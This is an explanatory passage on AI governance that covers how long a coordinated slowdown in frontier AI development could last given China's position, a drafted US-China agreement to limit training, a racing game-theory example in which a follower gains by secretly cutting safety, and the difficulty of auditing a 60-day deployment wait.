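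Rivals who don't join a slowdown limit how long the others can wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Lifland's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, so the Americans would probably keep their lead. A slowdown of a year or two could use it up. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chip export controls, which might lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would probably need China's agreement.

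Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and people could still use today's safe AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

*Racing to the Precipice* shows why trust alone would not be enough. Suppose two teams have a gap of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.8. Without an agreement, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, which gives the leader an expected utility of 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both agree to full safety, these rise to 1 and 0.2. But a follower that secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.8 wins the race and has an expected utility of about 0.8, four times what it gets by keeping the agreement.

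A 60-day wait would be hard to check from outside. Under annawang's proposal, developers would file codes with an auditor to prove when a version of a model existed, but it would be harder to prove what staff did with that version, since many experiments help both safety and capability. The proposal would also penalize developers for wrongly claiming that a model is exempt, and let the auditor allow early use in an emergency. Evaluators with employee-like access could examine research plans and records of model use. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators of this kind, but it can restrict what they publish, as it did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on its research speed.

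Publishing every company's exact capabilities might also speed up the race that the rules are supposed to slow, because teams in the model often become less careful when they can see how close their rivals are. Auditors could avoid much of this risk by keeping capability data confidential and publishing only whether each company has kept its commitments.
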